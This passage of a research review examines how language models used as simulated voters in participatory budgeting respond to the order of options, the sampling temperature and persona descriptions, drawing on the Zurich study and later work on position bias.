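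If the order of the list affected the students' votes, that effect is part of the result the models were compared with. GPT-4 was given the list in the same order, so some of its agreement with the students could come from the order affecting both in the same way. Showing the reversed list to half of a new group of students would measure the effect in people and give a fair comparison for the models.

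There is good reason to expect such an effect. Political scientists have long studied ballot order in elections, and Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, cite related evidence from online behavior. When the travel site Expedia randomized the ranking of its products, those placed higher attracted more attention and clicks. In eye-tracking experiments, people trusted the first results of a Google search too much, even when those results were less relevant. However, voters with firm views may be harder to sway than people browsing online.

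Fioravanti and Terzopoulou model voters who go down a list of projects and approve each one only if it is acceptable and better than every project they have already approved. In their example, five voters find two projects, a and b, acceptable. Two of them prefer a and three prefer b.

- If everyone sees their favourite first, they approve only that project, and b wins by 3 votes to 2.
- If everyone sees a first, the two who prefer it approve only a. The other three approve a, then see something better and approve b as well. Now a wins by 5 votes to 3.

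The winner has changed even though everyone's preferences are the same. The paper proves that this can happen under every approval-based voting rule except those that ignore the ballots and always choose the same winner.

The model also allows ballots that look irrational. A voter who prefers x to y and y to z, and sees them in the order z, x, y, will approve z and x but reject y. If voters behave like this, they can reject a project they prefer to one they approved.

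The Zurich students can't have followed this rule strictly. If the order of the list was unrelated to their preferences, even a student who found all 24 projects acceptable would have approved fewer than four on average, but the median was 10. The students could see many projects at once and go back to earlier ones, which probably weakens this kind of bias. The model describes a possible mechanism in its strictest form and doesn't estimate how strong it is in practice.

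### Swapping two candidates

The order of the options can decide a simulated vote even when the ballot has only two candidates, though it has less room to matter than in a list of 24 projects. *FLOCK VOTE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the 2024 American presidential election with 1,000 voters in each of seven swing states, mainly using a 2024 version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Each simulated voter gave the probability of voting for Trump, for Harris, and for someone else or nobody.

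The answer had to follow a fixed form, with a line for each of the three possibilities. In one test, the researchers changed only the order of the two candidates on this form, and some of the simulated voters switched sides. The paper prints the answers of one who switched, described as a Protestant woman in Pennsylvania aged 75 or over.

| Line on the form | Trump listed first | Harris listed first |
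|---|---|---|
| First | Trump 0.3 | Harris 0.3 |
| Second | Harris 0.5 | Trump 0.5 |
| Third | Other or not voting 0.2 | Other or not voting 0.2 |

Both columns have the same numbers in the same order, so for this voter the model seems to have filled in 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 regardless of which candidate was on which line. The candidate listed second had the advantage, so this is not a primacy effect. Random sampling is an unlikely explanation, because Zhou and colleagues ran these tests at a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose the most likely token at each step.

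One printed example can't show how common such voters are, but a few could change the result of a close race. In the main simulation, Harris won Nevada by 0.17 percentage points. Each voter who flips in this way changes the margin by 0.4 of a vote, so about five such voters in every 1,000 would be enough to change the winner.

Simulated support for the Democrats in Pennsylvania also varied with the background information in the prompt, from 36.2% to 58.6% across eight versions. Zhou and colleagues describe these versions as neutral rewordings, although they also differ in how much detail they contain. Correcting for candidate order alone would therefore not make the simulation stable.

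### Longer lists

Participatory budgeting ballots can be much longer than the one in Zurich. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle lists that grow from 5 to 160 options. Each task had one right answer, such as the relevant document or the correct diagnosis, and they spread the right answers evenly over the list.

The models became less accurate as the lists of options grew. When asked to pick out the relevant document, the small model Phi-4-mini fell from 88% with 5 options to 29% with 160. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 95% to 62%, and the larger Qwen3-30B only from 99% to 91%. Adding irrelevant text to a short list did not cause a similar drop, so the length of the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

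The models' choices also shifted towards the top of the list. With 160 possible diagnoses, an unbiased model would choose from the first 32 about 20% of the time. Qwen3-30B did so 46% of the time, Phi-4-mini 69% and Llama-3.1-8B 81%. Lin and colleagues then reversed the numbers while keeping the options in place, as the Zurich team had done. The models still preferred the early options, so the effect came from the options' position rather than their numbers.

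To see how the preference arises, they found the wrong answer that a model rated highest and inserted the right answer at different places in the list. The later the right answer appeared, the less often it displaced the wrong one. This pattern resembles the behavior of the voters in Fioravanti and Terzopoulou's model, who judge later projects against earlier ones, but the similarity doesn't prove that the same process is at work.

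A list of 24 projects is near the short end of this range, where the effect is weaker. This may be one reason the Zurich study found no clear primacy effect. LLaMA-2 and Llama-3.1-8B may also favor different positions in the list.

Stronger models handle long lists better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time among 160 options, but only 49% of the time among 640. These figures measure accuracy, which can fall for reasons unrelated to the position of the options.

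### Newer models on factual questions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on larger models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They used about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, with four options per question, labelled A to D. They asked every question four times, placing the right answer at A, then B, C and D. They measured a model's bias as the gap between its best and worst accuracy over the four positions.

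The next table shows this gap in percentage points. The first column of figures is for direct answers, and the other columns are for answers where the models were instructed to think step by step.

| Model | English, direct | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
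| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

In English, the gap is about 5 points or less for all eight models in the study when they think step by step. Larger models tend to have smaller gaps, but Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-32B when answering directly. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, so a model tested in English may not behave the same way in another language. Cities hold participatory budgeting votes in the local language, and the study covers only five languages.

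Examples in the prompt can also introduce a bias. When Li and colleagues added five sample questions with answers, the gap grew from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Showing a model a sample ballot to explain the format could cause a similar problem.

The bias nearly disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.2 ran in its thinking mode, in which it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Li and colleagues conclude that such models are almost immune to position bias but use more computation and take longer to answer.

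This test always labels the options A to D from top to bottom, so it can't separate the effect of position from that of the label. It therefore can't show whether newer models are still sensitive to numbering, as GPT-4 was in the Zurich study. In a separate test with 20 documents, most models did best when the relevant document was at the beginning or the end. A correlation like the one in the Zurich study would largely miss this pattern.

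### Questions with no right answer

An option's position matters most when a model has little reason to choose one option over another. A model that knows the answer to an exam question strongly favours one option, but it may have almost no preference between a neighbourhood garden and a music studio. A model with a small position bias on factual questions could therefore still have a large one when it votes.

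A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model chooses between A and B, and standing first always gives an option the same small advantage. The probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d \pm b)}}$$

Here *d* measures how strongly the model favours A over B on their merits, and *b* is the advantage of standing first, which is added when A comes first and subtracted when B does. With *b* set at 0.5, the results are:

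| Chance of choosing A with no position effect | A listed first | A listed second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| 95% | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
| 99% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 1 point |

The same bias that lowers a model's score by 1 point on an easy exam question can shift an evenly balanced vote by 24 points. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found that as their lists grew, the models' scores for the right answer moved closer to those for the best wrong answer, and the preference for early options became stronger.

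Extended reasoning could help with votes too, if it makes a model compare all the options before choosing one. But some of its benefit on factual tasks comes from working out which answer is right. Li and colleagues examined 65 multi-document questions on which thinking mode improved DeepSeek-V3.2's results. In about two thirds of them, the model had become better at reconciling conflicting documents or finding the relevant one. A vote between a garden and a studio has no correct answer to work out, and a model can write a plausible argument for either.

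With Lin and colleagues' long lists, step-by-step reasoning made Llama-3.1-8B more accurate overall but barely reduced its preference for early options. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and the result may not hold for a large one trained to reason at length.

Swapping the order of the options changed between 12 and 31% of political choices in tests from Chile, France and Brazil. A low score for position bias on exam questions therefore does not remove the need to swap the options on the actual ballot. A later section describes these tests and a check of order consistency in the Brazilian policy study by Gudiño and colleagues. For a current reasoning model, the most useful test would be to repeat the Zurich design, running the original list twice and then the reversed order and the reversed numbers.

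### Shuffling the list

The usual remedy is to show the options in many different orders and combine the answers. If every project appears equally often at the top, in the middle and at the bottom, position gives no project a systematic advantage in the totals.

Changing the order for each voter adds little work in a simulated electorate, because the researcher already runs the model once per voter. The researcher doesn't need to try every possible order, which would be impossible with 24 projects. Rotating the list one place at a time gives 24 orders in which each project occupies every position once. With 192 ballots, each project would appear in each position eight times. However, rotation leaves most projects with the same neighbours, so random orders are better if the comparison with the previous project matters. The project numbers also need to be shuffled separately, or any effect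 of the numbers themselves will remain.

Stabilising the answer for a single voter takes more computation, because the model has to vote several times on that person's behalf. Lin and colleagues tested a version of this method with 160 options. They showed Llama-3.1-8B several shuffled lists, collected the answers it chose, and had it make a final choice among them if they differed. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 76.5%, but each question required an average of 5.76 calls to the model and took about three and a half times as long.

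The size of that gain is uncertain. In another test in the same paper, which appears to use the same model, task and number of options, the method averaged 54.4% over five sets of random orders. By that figure, shuffling brought no improvement. Lin and colleagues also found that adding more shuffled lists did not always help.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou point out that in real elections, random ballot orders may seem less transparent or less uniform to voters, and that a fair average over many possible orders doesn't guarantee a fair result in the one election that takes place. With a fixed order, however, whoever sets it may be able to influence the outcome. In their model, an organiser who knows nothing about the voters can't safely exploit the order under most reasonable rules, but even limited knowledge of the voters' preferences can be enough. With simulated voters, the person who writes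 the prompt can try several orders in advance and keep the one that gives the result they want.

Combining the votes from both orders can also hide unstable ballots. Suppose two models each simulate 100 voters choosing between bike lanes and a festival, and the researcher runs every voter once with each order. In the first model, 50 voters choose the lanes both times and 50 choose the festival both times. The second model always picks whichever option is listed first. Both models' combined votes split evenly, but in the second model every voter switches when the order changes. If the real vote was close to even, the second model would look accurate even though its choices don't depend on any information about the voters.

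The woman in Pennsylvania is a milder case. The model gave a clear lead to a different candidate in each of its two answers for her, but averaging them gives 0.4 for Trump and 0.4 for Harris, as if she were undecided. The average may be good enough for a forecast, but it can't determine how to cast an absent voter's ballot.

Researchers who shuffle the options should therefore also report how many simulated voters change their choice when the order changes. Repeating the question with the options in the same order can't show this, because a model that always picks the top option will give the same answer every time.

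Shuffling the options can also make simulated voters look more diverse than they are. If a model always approved the first five projects on the list, a fixed order would produce 180 identical ballots. With a random order for each ballot, the model's 900 votes would be spread almost evenly over the 24 projects, and the average Jaccard distance between ballots would rise from zero to about 0.87.

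## Changing the sampling temperature

Raising the sampling temperature also makes simulated voters look more varied without giving them different preferences. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 at five temperatures, looking for one that made the ballots as varied as the students' while keeping the result close to the students' result. They found that these two aims conflicted, although their figures show this less clearly than their conclusion suggests.

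### What temperature does to a single choice

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here *s* is a token's score and *T* is the temperature. Suppose there are three tokens, with scores of 3, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the first token's share is 20.1/23.8, or 84%.

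| Temperature | Score 3 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% |

A higher temperature makes the shares more equal but never changes their order. Near zero, the top token gets almost the entire share, and at a very high temperature each of the three tokens gets about a third.

A ballot consists of several tokens, so the rule holds only approximately for the whole ballot. Suppose a model has to name two projects. At a temperature of 1, it starts with project 5 in 60% of runs and with project 17 in the other 40%. After project 5 it adds project 11 or 24 with equal probability, and after project 17 it always adds project 23.

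| Ballot | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 11 | 30% | 35% |
| 5 and 24 | 30% | 35% |
| 17 and 23 | 40% | 31% |

The most common ballot at a temperature of 1 is the least common at 0.5, and project 11 overtakes project 17 in total votes. Changing the temperature can therefore reorder the collective ranking, even though it never changes how tokens rank by probability at any one step.

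### The Zurich sweep from 0 to 2

Yang and colleagues collected ballots at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, without personas. The τ between LLaMA-2's ranking of the projects and the students' ranking was close to zero at every temperature. This is unsurprising, because raising the temperature spreads a model's choices more evenly, which does little to correct them when the model favours the wrong projects.

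GPT-4's votes matched the students' most closely at a temperature of 1. The next table compares that setting with a temperature of 1.5 and with random ballots. The last column converts each average distance into a rough number of projects that two ballots share.

| GPT-4's temperature | τ with the students | Average Jaccard distance between ballots | Projects in common, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
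| 1 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| Random ballots | 0 | 0.874 | 1.0 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 made the ballots much more varied and hardly changed their agreement with the students' votes. The fall of 0.02 in τ is equivalent to about three of the 276 pairs of projects changing order. A second run at the same temperature could easily differ by that much, so these figures don't show that the extra variety reduced agreement.

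There was no trade-off below 1 either. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, GPT-4's ballots became more varied and its result came closer to the students' result. Some of that improvement may come from the way τ treats ties. When all 180 ballots are identical, five projects have 180 votes each and the other 19 have none. Only the 95 pairs with one project from each group then count, so by the formula that Yang and colleagues print, τ can't exceed 95/276, or 0.34, even if the five projects are the students' five favourites. GPT-4's ballots were very similar at low temperatures, which would have limited its τ in the same way.

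The case for a trade-off between diversity and accuracy depends on the results at the highest temperatures. Yang and colleagues report that at higher temperatures the models matched the students' range of preferences but voted more randomly and less accurately.

Matching the students' range is a weak achievement, because a model may do so whichever projects it tends to choose. If 180 voters each choose five of 24 projects, two ballots must have about one project in common on average, however much the voters disagree. This limits the average distance between ballots to about 0.89, and random ballots almost reach that limit at 0.874. The students had some shared favourites, so their average was probably lower than that of random ballots. As the temperature rises, a model's ballots move from nearly identical towards random, and their average distance may equal the students' at some temperature.

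The paper suggests in its results section that a temperature of 1.5 balances diversity against agreement with people, but it concludes that no temperature preserved both. These claims are compatible if 1.5 is only the best of the five settings, since a τ of 0.37 means agreement on just over two thirds of the pairs of projects, compared with half for a random order. The paper's conclusion is the safer claim. The fall in τ supports it, but a stronger reason is that all the extra variety at 1.5 came from voters with the same prompt.

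### Noise within one voter and differences between voters

Votes for a project can vary for two reasons. Each voter may be unsure, or different voters may want different things. If *p* is the probability that a particular voter supports the project, the total variance of the votes splits into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{E[p(1-p)]}_{\text{noise within voters}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p)}_{\text{differences between voters}}$$

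Suppose 50 of 100 residents always vote for a festival and the other 50 never do. The variance in their votes is 0.25, all of it from differences between voters. If a model answers one prompt 100 times, with a 50% chance of choosing the festival each time, the variance is also 0.25, but all of it is noise. The festival gets about 50 votes in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by the vote total.

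With identical prompts, *p* is the same for every simulated voter. Raising the temperature changes *p*, but the second part of the variance remains zero at every temperature.

Noise alone can produce distances between ballots as large as GPT-4's. If a model cast the same five-project ballot half the time and a random ballot the other half, the average distance between its ballots would be 0.66, almost exactly GPT-4's figure at temperature 1.5. Its five favourites would still receive about 109 of a possible 180 votes each, and every other project about 19. GPT-4 surely didn't vote like this, but the example shows that a collective ranking can stay the same despite a lot of noise, because random votes spread evenly over the projects and leave the favourites on top.

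Most students named at least four of the same five favourites on their 5-approval and ranked ballots, which implies an average distance of about 0.25 to 0.35 between a student's two ballots. This gives a baseline for how much a single voter's answers vary. Two of GPT-4's answers to the same prompt were 0.44 apart at temperature 1 and 0.67 apart at 1.5.

At the standard temperature, GPT-4, when treated as a single voter, was less consistent than the students, and a higher temperature made it even less consistent. The comparison is rough because the students could remember their first answer but also had to switch ballot formats.

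Researchers can measure the two parts of the variance separately by giving each simulated voter the same ballot more than once. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, used a similar method with a personality questionnaire. They trained two small open models to answer according to five personality scores, and gave each simulated respondent a different set of scores. When 500 of these respondents took the questionnaire twice at a temperature of 1, their two sets of results had an average correlation of 0.63 to 0.69. Roughly two thirds of the variation therefore came from lasting differences between respondents, and one third from random sampling. Among 180 voters with identical prompts, the expected correlation would be zero.

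### Why GPT-4 still varied at temperature 0

At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software normally picks the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then produce the same ballot every time. LLaMA-2 behaved this way in Zurich, but GPT-4's ballots still varied.

Yang and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had implemented the formula differently. For example, if its software replaced 0 with a very small positive number, the model could select either of two tokens with almost equal scores.

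Rounding is a more likely cause. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A large model computes its scores from billions of such operations, usually with fewer digits.

A commercial service also processes many users' requests in batches. Batch size can change how the hardware divides up the sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the terms. As a result, the same prompt can get slightly different scores depending on the other requests being processed at that moment. This rarely matters when one token is far ahead, but if two projects are almost tied, it can change which one the model names first, and the rest of the ballot then depends on that choice.

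Batching would also explain why LLaMA-2 was different. The Zurich team used a downloadable version, and a program that handles one request at a time usually does its calculations in the same order each time. This is an inference, because outsiders can't inspect the software that ran GPT-4. Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values*, a documentation page from the time of the Gemini 1.5 models, warns that a small amount of variation is still possible at a temperature of 0, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI.

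### When temperature makes little difference

Newer models often give nearly the same answers at every temperature. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate a person's ability from 1 to 5 based on sentences containing "even" or "only". For the sentences with "only", people gave an average rating of 4.31, while the model answered 5 in all 2,400 runs at a temperature of 1. On a smaller set of sentences, the model's answers changed very little between temperatures of 0 and 2.

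The formula shows how this can happen. If the top answer leads its only rival by 2 points, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers its probability from 88% to 73%. With a lead of 10 points, its probability at a temperature of 2 is still 99.3%. Doubling the temperature therefore has little effect when the model gives the other answers almost no probability to begin with.

The same difference between models appears in word association, where there is no right answer and people's responses vary widely. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), 100 people gave an average of 38.4 different first responses to a word. At a temperature of 2, Mistral gave 33.8 and Llama 27.5, but Qwen, the largest of the three models, only 2.6. The models' responses also became less typical of people's as the temperature rose. These results are better evidence of a trade-off than the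 Zurich figures for GPT-4, though word association is very different from voting.

Surveys are closer to voting, and two recent studies of simulated respondents found that temperature had little effect. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), the average answers and their spread were highly stable across three temperatures. Individual respondents' answers changed more than these aggregates did, so a particular simulated voter might vote differently at another temperature even if the overall result is stable.

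*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested five models at six temperatures from 0 to 1.5, with 30 simulated respondents each time. Temperature had no detectable effect on the study's overall score for answer quality. For some of the models, the setting did nothing, so all six runs were at the same temperature. Their scores still varied by 0.12 and 0.08 between runs. A reader who didn't know the setting was inactive could easily have mistaken those differences for an effect of temperature.

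### When it does matter

Other studies did find an effect, and in most of them low temperatures made simulated answers worse. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), answers to several survey questions were concentrated on very few options at low temperatures. Higher temperatures largely fixed this but produced more invalid answers, so the researchers chose 0.9 as a compromise.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature made predictions of average survey answers less accurate with every kind of prompt. Temperature can change the average answer as well as the randomness. If the three tokens in the first example stand for the answers 1, 2 and 3 on a survey scale, the average answer is 1.02 at a temperature of 0.5, 1.20 at 1 and 1.51 at 2. Raising the temperature keeps the answers in the same order of likelihood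 but makes the less likely ones more likely, which moves the average towards the middle of the scale.

A higher temperature can also bring the spread of answers closer to people's. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated laboratory experiments on business decisions with language models. In its illustrated example, the models' answers bunched around a few values while people's covered a wide range, and raising the temperature narrowed the gap. The researchers gave the model up to three attempts at each answer and compared only the successful attempts with people's answers, so the comparison leaves out some of the drawbacks of a high temperature.

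Even when the spread of answers to one question improves, a simulated respondent's answers may not fit together. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) examined how strongly people's answers to one questionnaire correlate with their answers to another. All three models it tested moved further from the human pattern as the temperature rose above the default. Noise is a plausible reason, because random answers to either questionnaire weaken the correlation. The equivalent in an electorate would be a group with the right overall level of support for bike lanes, but in which that support no longer correlates with support for car-free streets.

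Milano and Marocco calibrated the temperature against human answers. They split their human respondents into two halves and tried nine temperatures from 0.4 to 1.2. They used the first half to choose the temperature at which the average and spread of the simulated answers came closest to people's, and the second half to check the results.

The models' answers matched people's best at an average temperature between 1.12 and 1.20, depending on the model and questionnaire. In three of the four combinations, the best temperature was 1.2, the highest tested, and the match was still improving there, so the true optimum may be higher. At lower temperatures, the models concentrated their answers on fewer options than people did.

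Calibrating the temperature barely affected which questions the simulated respondents tended to answer alike. Milano and Marocco measured this with a similarity score that is 1 when the simulated and human patterns are the same. The score varied by only 0.015 to 0.046 on average across the whole range of temperatures. They conclude that temperature adjusts the spread of answers to each question but leaves the deeper structure of the answers almost unchanged.

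This use of temperature is more defensible than the search for a human-like distance in Zurich, because these simulated respondents differed from one another before any random sampling. The result may not apply to ordinary prompted models, since Milano and Marocco trained theirs on the answers of 15,775 people. It also covers temperatures only up to 1.2, lower than those at which the Zurich ballots became most random.

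No single temperature suits every purpose. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, a study of policy choices in Chile, France and Brazil, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) found that changing the temperature didn't steadily improve every measure of similarity to people. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) found no prompting or inference setting that covered the variety of real respondents as well as a simple statistical model did.

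### How much the researcher's choices matter

Researchers have to choose many settings, including temperature, often with little reason to prefer one value to another. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much such choices can change the findings by simulating 85 real survey respondents in 252 ways. These combined nine models with different temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, amounts of personal information, and ways of presenting the questions.

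One of his tests was whether the simulated answers reproduced the correlation between belief in a just world and a preference between racial groups, which was 0.26 among the real respondents. The 252 versions gave correlations from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. Changing only the temperature had these results:

| Temperature | Correlation in the simulated answers |
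|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

The figures fall, rise and fall again, so they are not evidence of a simple relationship between temperature and accuracy. Some of the movement is probably chance, since a correlation based on 85 people has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. The human figure is just as uncertain. But randomness in the models' output can't explain the overall range, because when Cummins looked only at versions with a temperature of 0, where there is little randomness, the correlations still ran from −0.40 to 0.78.

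In a second study, Cummins reanalysed a widely cited 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 filled in missing answers for American survey respondents. The links between questions in the original simulation had a correlation of 0.72 with those in the human data. Cummins tried 66 alternative versions on 500 of the respondents, and the correlations for the 53 that gave usable results ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Depending on the version used, a researcher could have concluded that the method works well or that it hardly works.

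The best version in this second study used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5. In the first study, the same model and temperature, with full personal information, did worse than about three quarters of the versions. The best temperature for one question is therefore a poor guide to the best for another, and the 1.5 that Yang and colleagues suggest for a budget vote may not suit a different ballot.

A setting chosen because it gave the best results may do worse on new respondents. Cummins chose the best version using half of the respondents and tested it on the other half. In the first study, the chosen version missed the human correlation by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.381 in the second. The second study had a larger sample, and the drop between halves was much smaller, from 0.88 to 0.80. The Zurich team compared all five temperatures against the same 180 students, so any setting's apparent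 advantage needs to be tested on other voters.

Cummins recommends that researchers decide in advance what the simulation has to get right, and report how the findings change across all reasonable settings. For a simulated vote, that would mean publishing the results of several runs at each of several temperatures.

### Which models still have the setting

Researchers can no longer repeat the Zurich sweep on some of the leading commercial models. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they have turned reasoning off. Users can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't choose a temperature. They can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but a sweep would show only how these models vote without reasoning.

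Anthropic has made a similar change. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, states that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature and that the setting is ignored if included. Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error for any value other than the default, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model*, a post on a software company's support site.

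Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1 and warns that lower values can make the model repeat itself or perform worse. Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the setting, and that Google plans to have later generations reject it.

If a model ignores the temperature setting without returning an error, it will produce ballots as usual, and a sweep from 0 to 2 will consist of repeat runs at a single temperature, as happened in *Plausible but Not Valid*. A simple check is to compare many runs at the two extremes. If the answers are equally varied at both, either the setting has no effect or the model is too confident for it to matter.

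Researchers can still set any temperature on models they download and run themselves, such as Llama and Qwen. For commercial models with a fixed temperature, the main way left to vary simulated voters is to tell the model who each voter is.

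## Describing the voter to the model

Without a description of the voter, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 voted by their default preferences. Yang and colleagues also ran the vote after giving each of the 180 simulated voters a persona based on one real student. The personas brought both models' votes closer to the students', but GPT-4 relied on the few facts in them more heavily than the students did. Studies of national elections have since found similar errors, some of which affect particular groups of voters much more than others.

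### From survey answers to a persona

Yang and colleagues built the personas from the students' own survey answers. They used stated preferences rather than personal details such as age or income, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid stereotypes.

A program turned each student's answers into a persona a few sentences long. If the student gave a category more than 50 of the 100 points, the persona used the phrase "a strong preference for". For scores between 33 and 50 it used "prefer", and the program left out categories that scored below 33. The paper includes one student's answers and the resulting persona.

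| Survey item | Student's answer | In the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 60 points | Strong preference for transport |
| Nature | 30 points | Left out |
| Culture | 10 points | Left out |
| District | Nord | A student from Nord |
| How connected the student feels | A lot | Left out |
| Importance of district | Moderate | Moderately important |
| Importance of category | Very | Very important |
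| Importance of cost | Not at all | Not important at all |
| Importance of a project's chance of winning | Moderate | Left out |

The rule discards a lot of information. This student gave nature half as many points as transport, but the model received no sign of interest in nature. A student who gave transport 51 points and one who gave it 95 would get the same wording. Someone who split the points 40, 32 and 28 would appear to care about only one category.

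The personas also contain information that an AI representative wouldn't have about somebody who hasn't voted. The students rated the importance of district, category and cost after voting, so those ratings partly describe the votes the model had to predict.

### How much the personas helped

Personas improved both individual and collective agreement.

| Voters | Average Jaccard similarity with the matching student | τ with the students' ranking |
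|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, no persona | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA-2, persona | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4, no persona | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, persona | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Random ballots | 0.13 | 0 |

Without personas, LLaMA-2's agreement with individual students was barely above chance. Personas brought it to 0.21, which is clearly better than chance, but the τ of 0.12 for the collective ranking is still within the range that unrelated rankings produce. LLaMA-2 may have picked the right category for many students but the wrong projects within it, which would raise individual agreement without producing the right collective ranking.

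GPT-4's gain is larger. Its ballots went from sharing about 1.5 of five projects with the matching student to about 2.3. The rise in τ means its ranking put about 21 more of the 276 pairs of projects in the students' order. Even so, more than half the projects on a typical GPT-4 ballot were not on the student's.

These averages don't show how much of the gain comes from information about the individual. Personas also reduced GPT-4's general preference for transport, and a ballot with a more typical mix of projects would match any student's ballot better. The researchers could test this by comparing each persona ballot with a randomly chosen student's ballot. If the similarity stayed near 0.30, the personas would have made GPT-4 better at imitating students in general but no better at representing a particular one.

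### Following the description too closely

Yang and colleagues also checked how often voters chose projects in their own district and favourite category. The students gave nearly half of their votes to these projects. GPT-4 with personas gave them a larger share, and LLaMA-2 without personas voted much like a random voter.

The "nearly half" probably refers to district and category separately. If so, the students favoured their own district and category but still cast slightly more than half of their votes outside each. Each district has six of the 24 projects and each category has eight, so random ballots would give 25% and 33%. The figure can't refer only to projects that match a voter on both counts, because there are just two of them and they can fill at most 40% of a five-project ballot. It is unlikely to refer to projects that match on at least one count, because there are 12 of those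 and random ballots would give them half of the votes anyway.

That figure also provides a baseline for judging the models. A rule that picked five projects at random from each student's favourite category would share about 1.5 projects with the student's ballot. LLaMA-2's persona ballots shared about 1.7, little better than this rule, which needs no language model. GPT-4's shared about 2.3, which is clearly better.

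GPT-4 may have followed the personas too closely because they contained only a district, a category and three ratings. A real student may have other reasons for a vote, such as swimming in another district, having friends across the city or disliking speed bumps. The voting prompt also asked for projects chosen out of "personal interest", which makes the stated interests look like the right basis for every choice.

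The scoring rule probably added to the problem. In one printed example, GPT-4 voted as a student who fits the persona in the table above and chose five transport projects. If the student had divided five votes in proportion to the 100 points, they would have given three to transport and one or two to nature. Testing a persona with all three scores would show whether GPT-4 exaggerates preferences or just wasn't given the weaker ones.

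### Concern for others or missing preferences

Yang and colleagues suggest that the students voted more widely because they also considered the interests of the community. This is possible, since people do vote for things they won't use. But the researchers never asked the students whom they were trying to benefit, and several other explanations fit the votes.

The survey may have missed what the students wanted for themselves. It asked about three broad categories, and a student who prefers culture may still care more about a free bathing area than about a music studio on the other side of the city. A project's location is also a poor indicator of who benefits. Trees in a central square are useful to students from every district, so a student from Nord can vote for them out of self-interest.

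The students' bonus for backing winning projects may also have drawn a few votes away from projects in their own district. Some of the variety in their votes must be inconsistency, since most students changed at least one of their five choices between two ballots.

The votes on the children's projects are evidence against the researchers' suggestion. Most students would get little direct benefit from the children's festival, so it's a natural choice for students voting on behalf of others, but few chose it. This evidence is weak because they may have thought other groups deserved the money more. To test the suggestion further, researchers could ask voters to rate each project's value to themselves and its value to the city, then see which rating better predicts their votes.

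How to improve the personas depends on which explanation is right. If the students were voting for the community, a persona should include how much weight the voter gives to other people. If the survey missed the students' personal preferences, it needs better questions, and telling the model to be public-spirited would add another error.

### Reasoning before the vote

The Zurich team also asked the models to reason before voting, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. The model first explained how its interests might influence its choices, and only then saw the list of projects. Yang and colleagues chose this order so that the model couldn't pick projects and then make up reasons for them.

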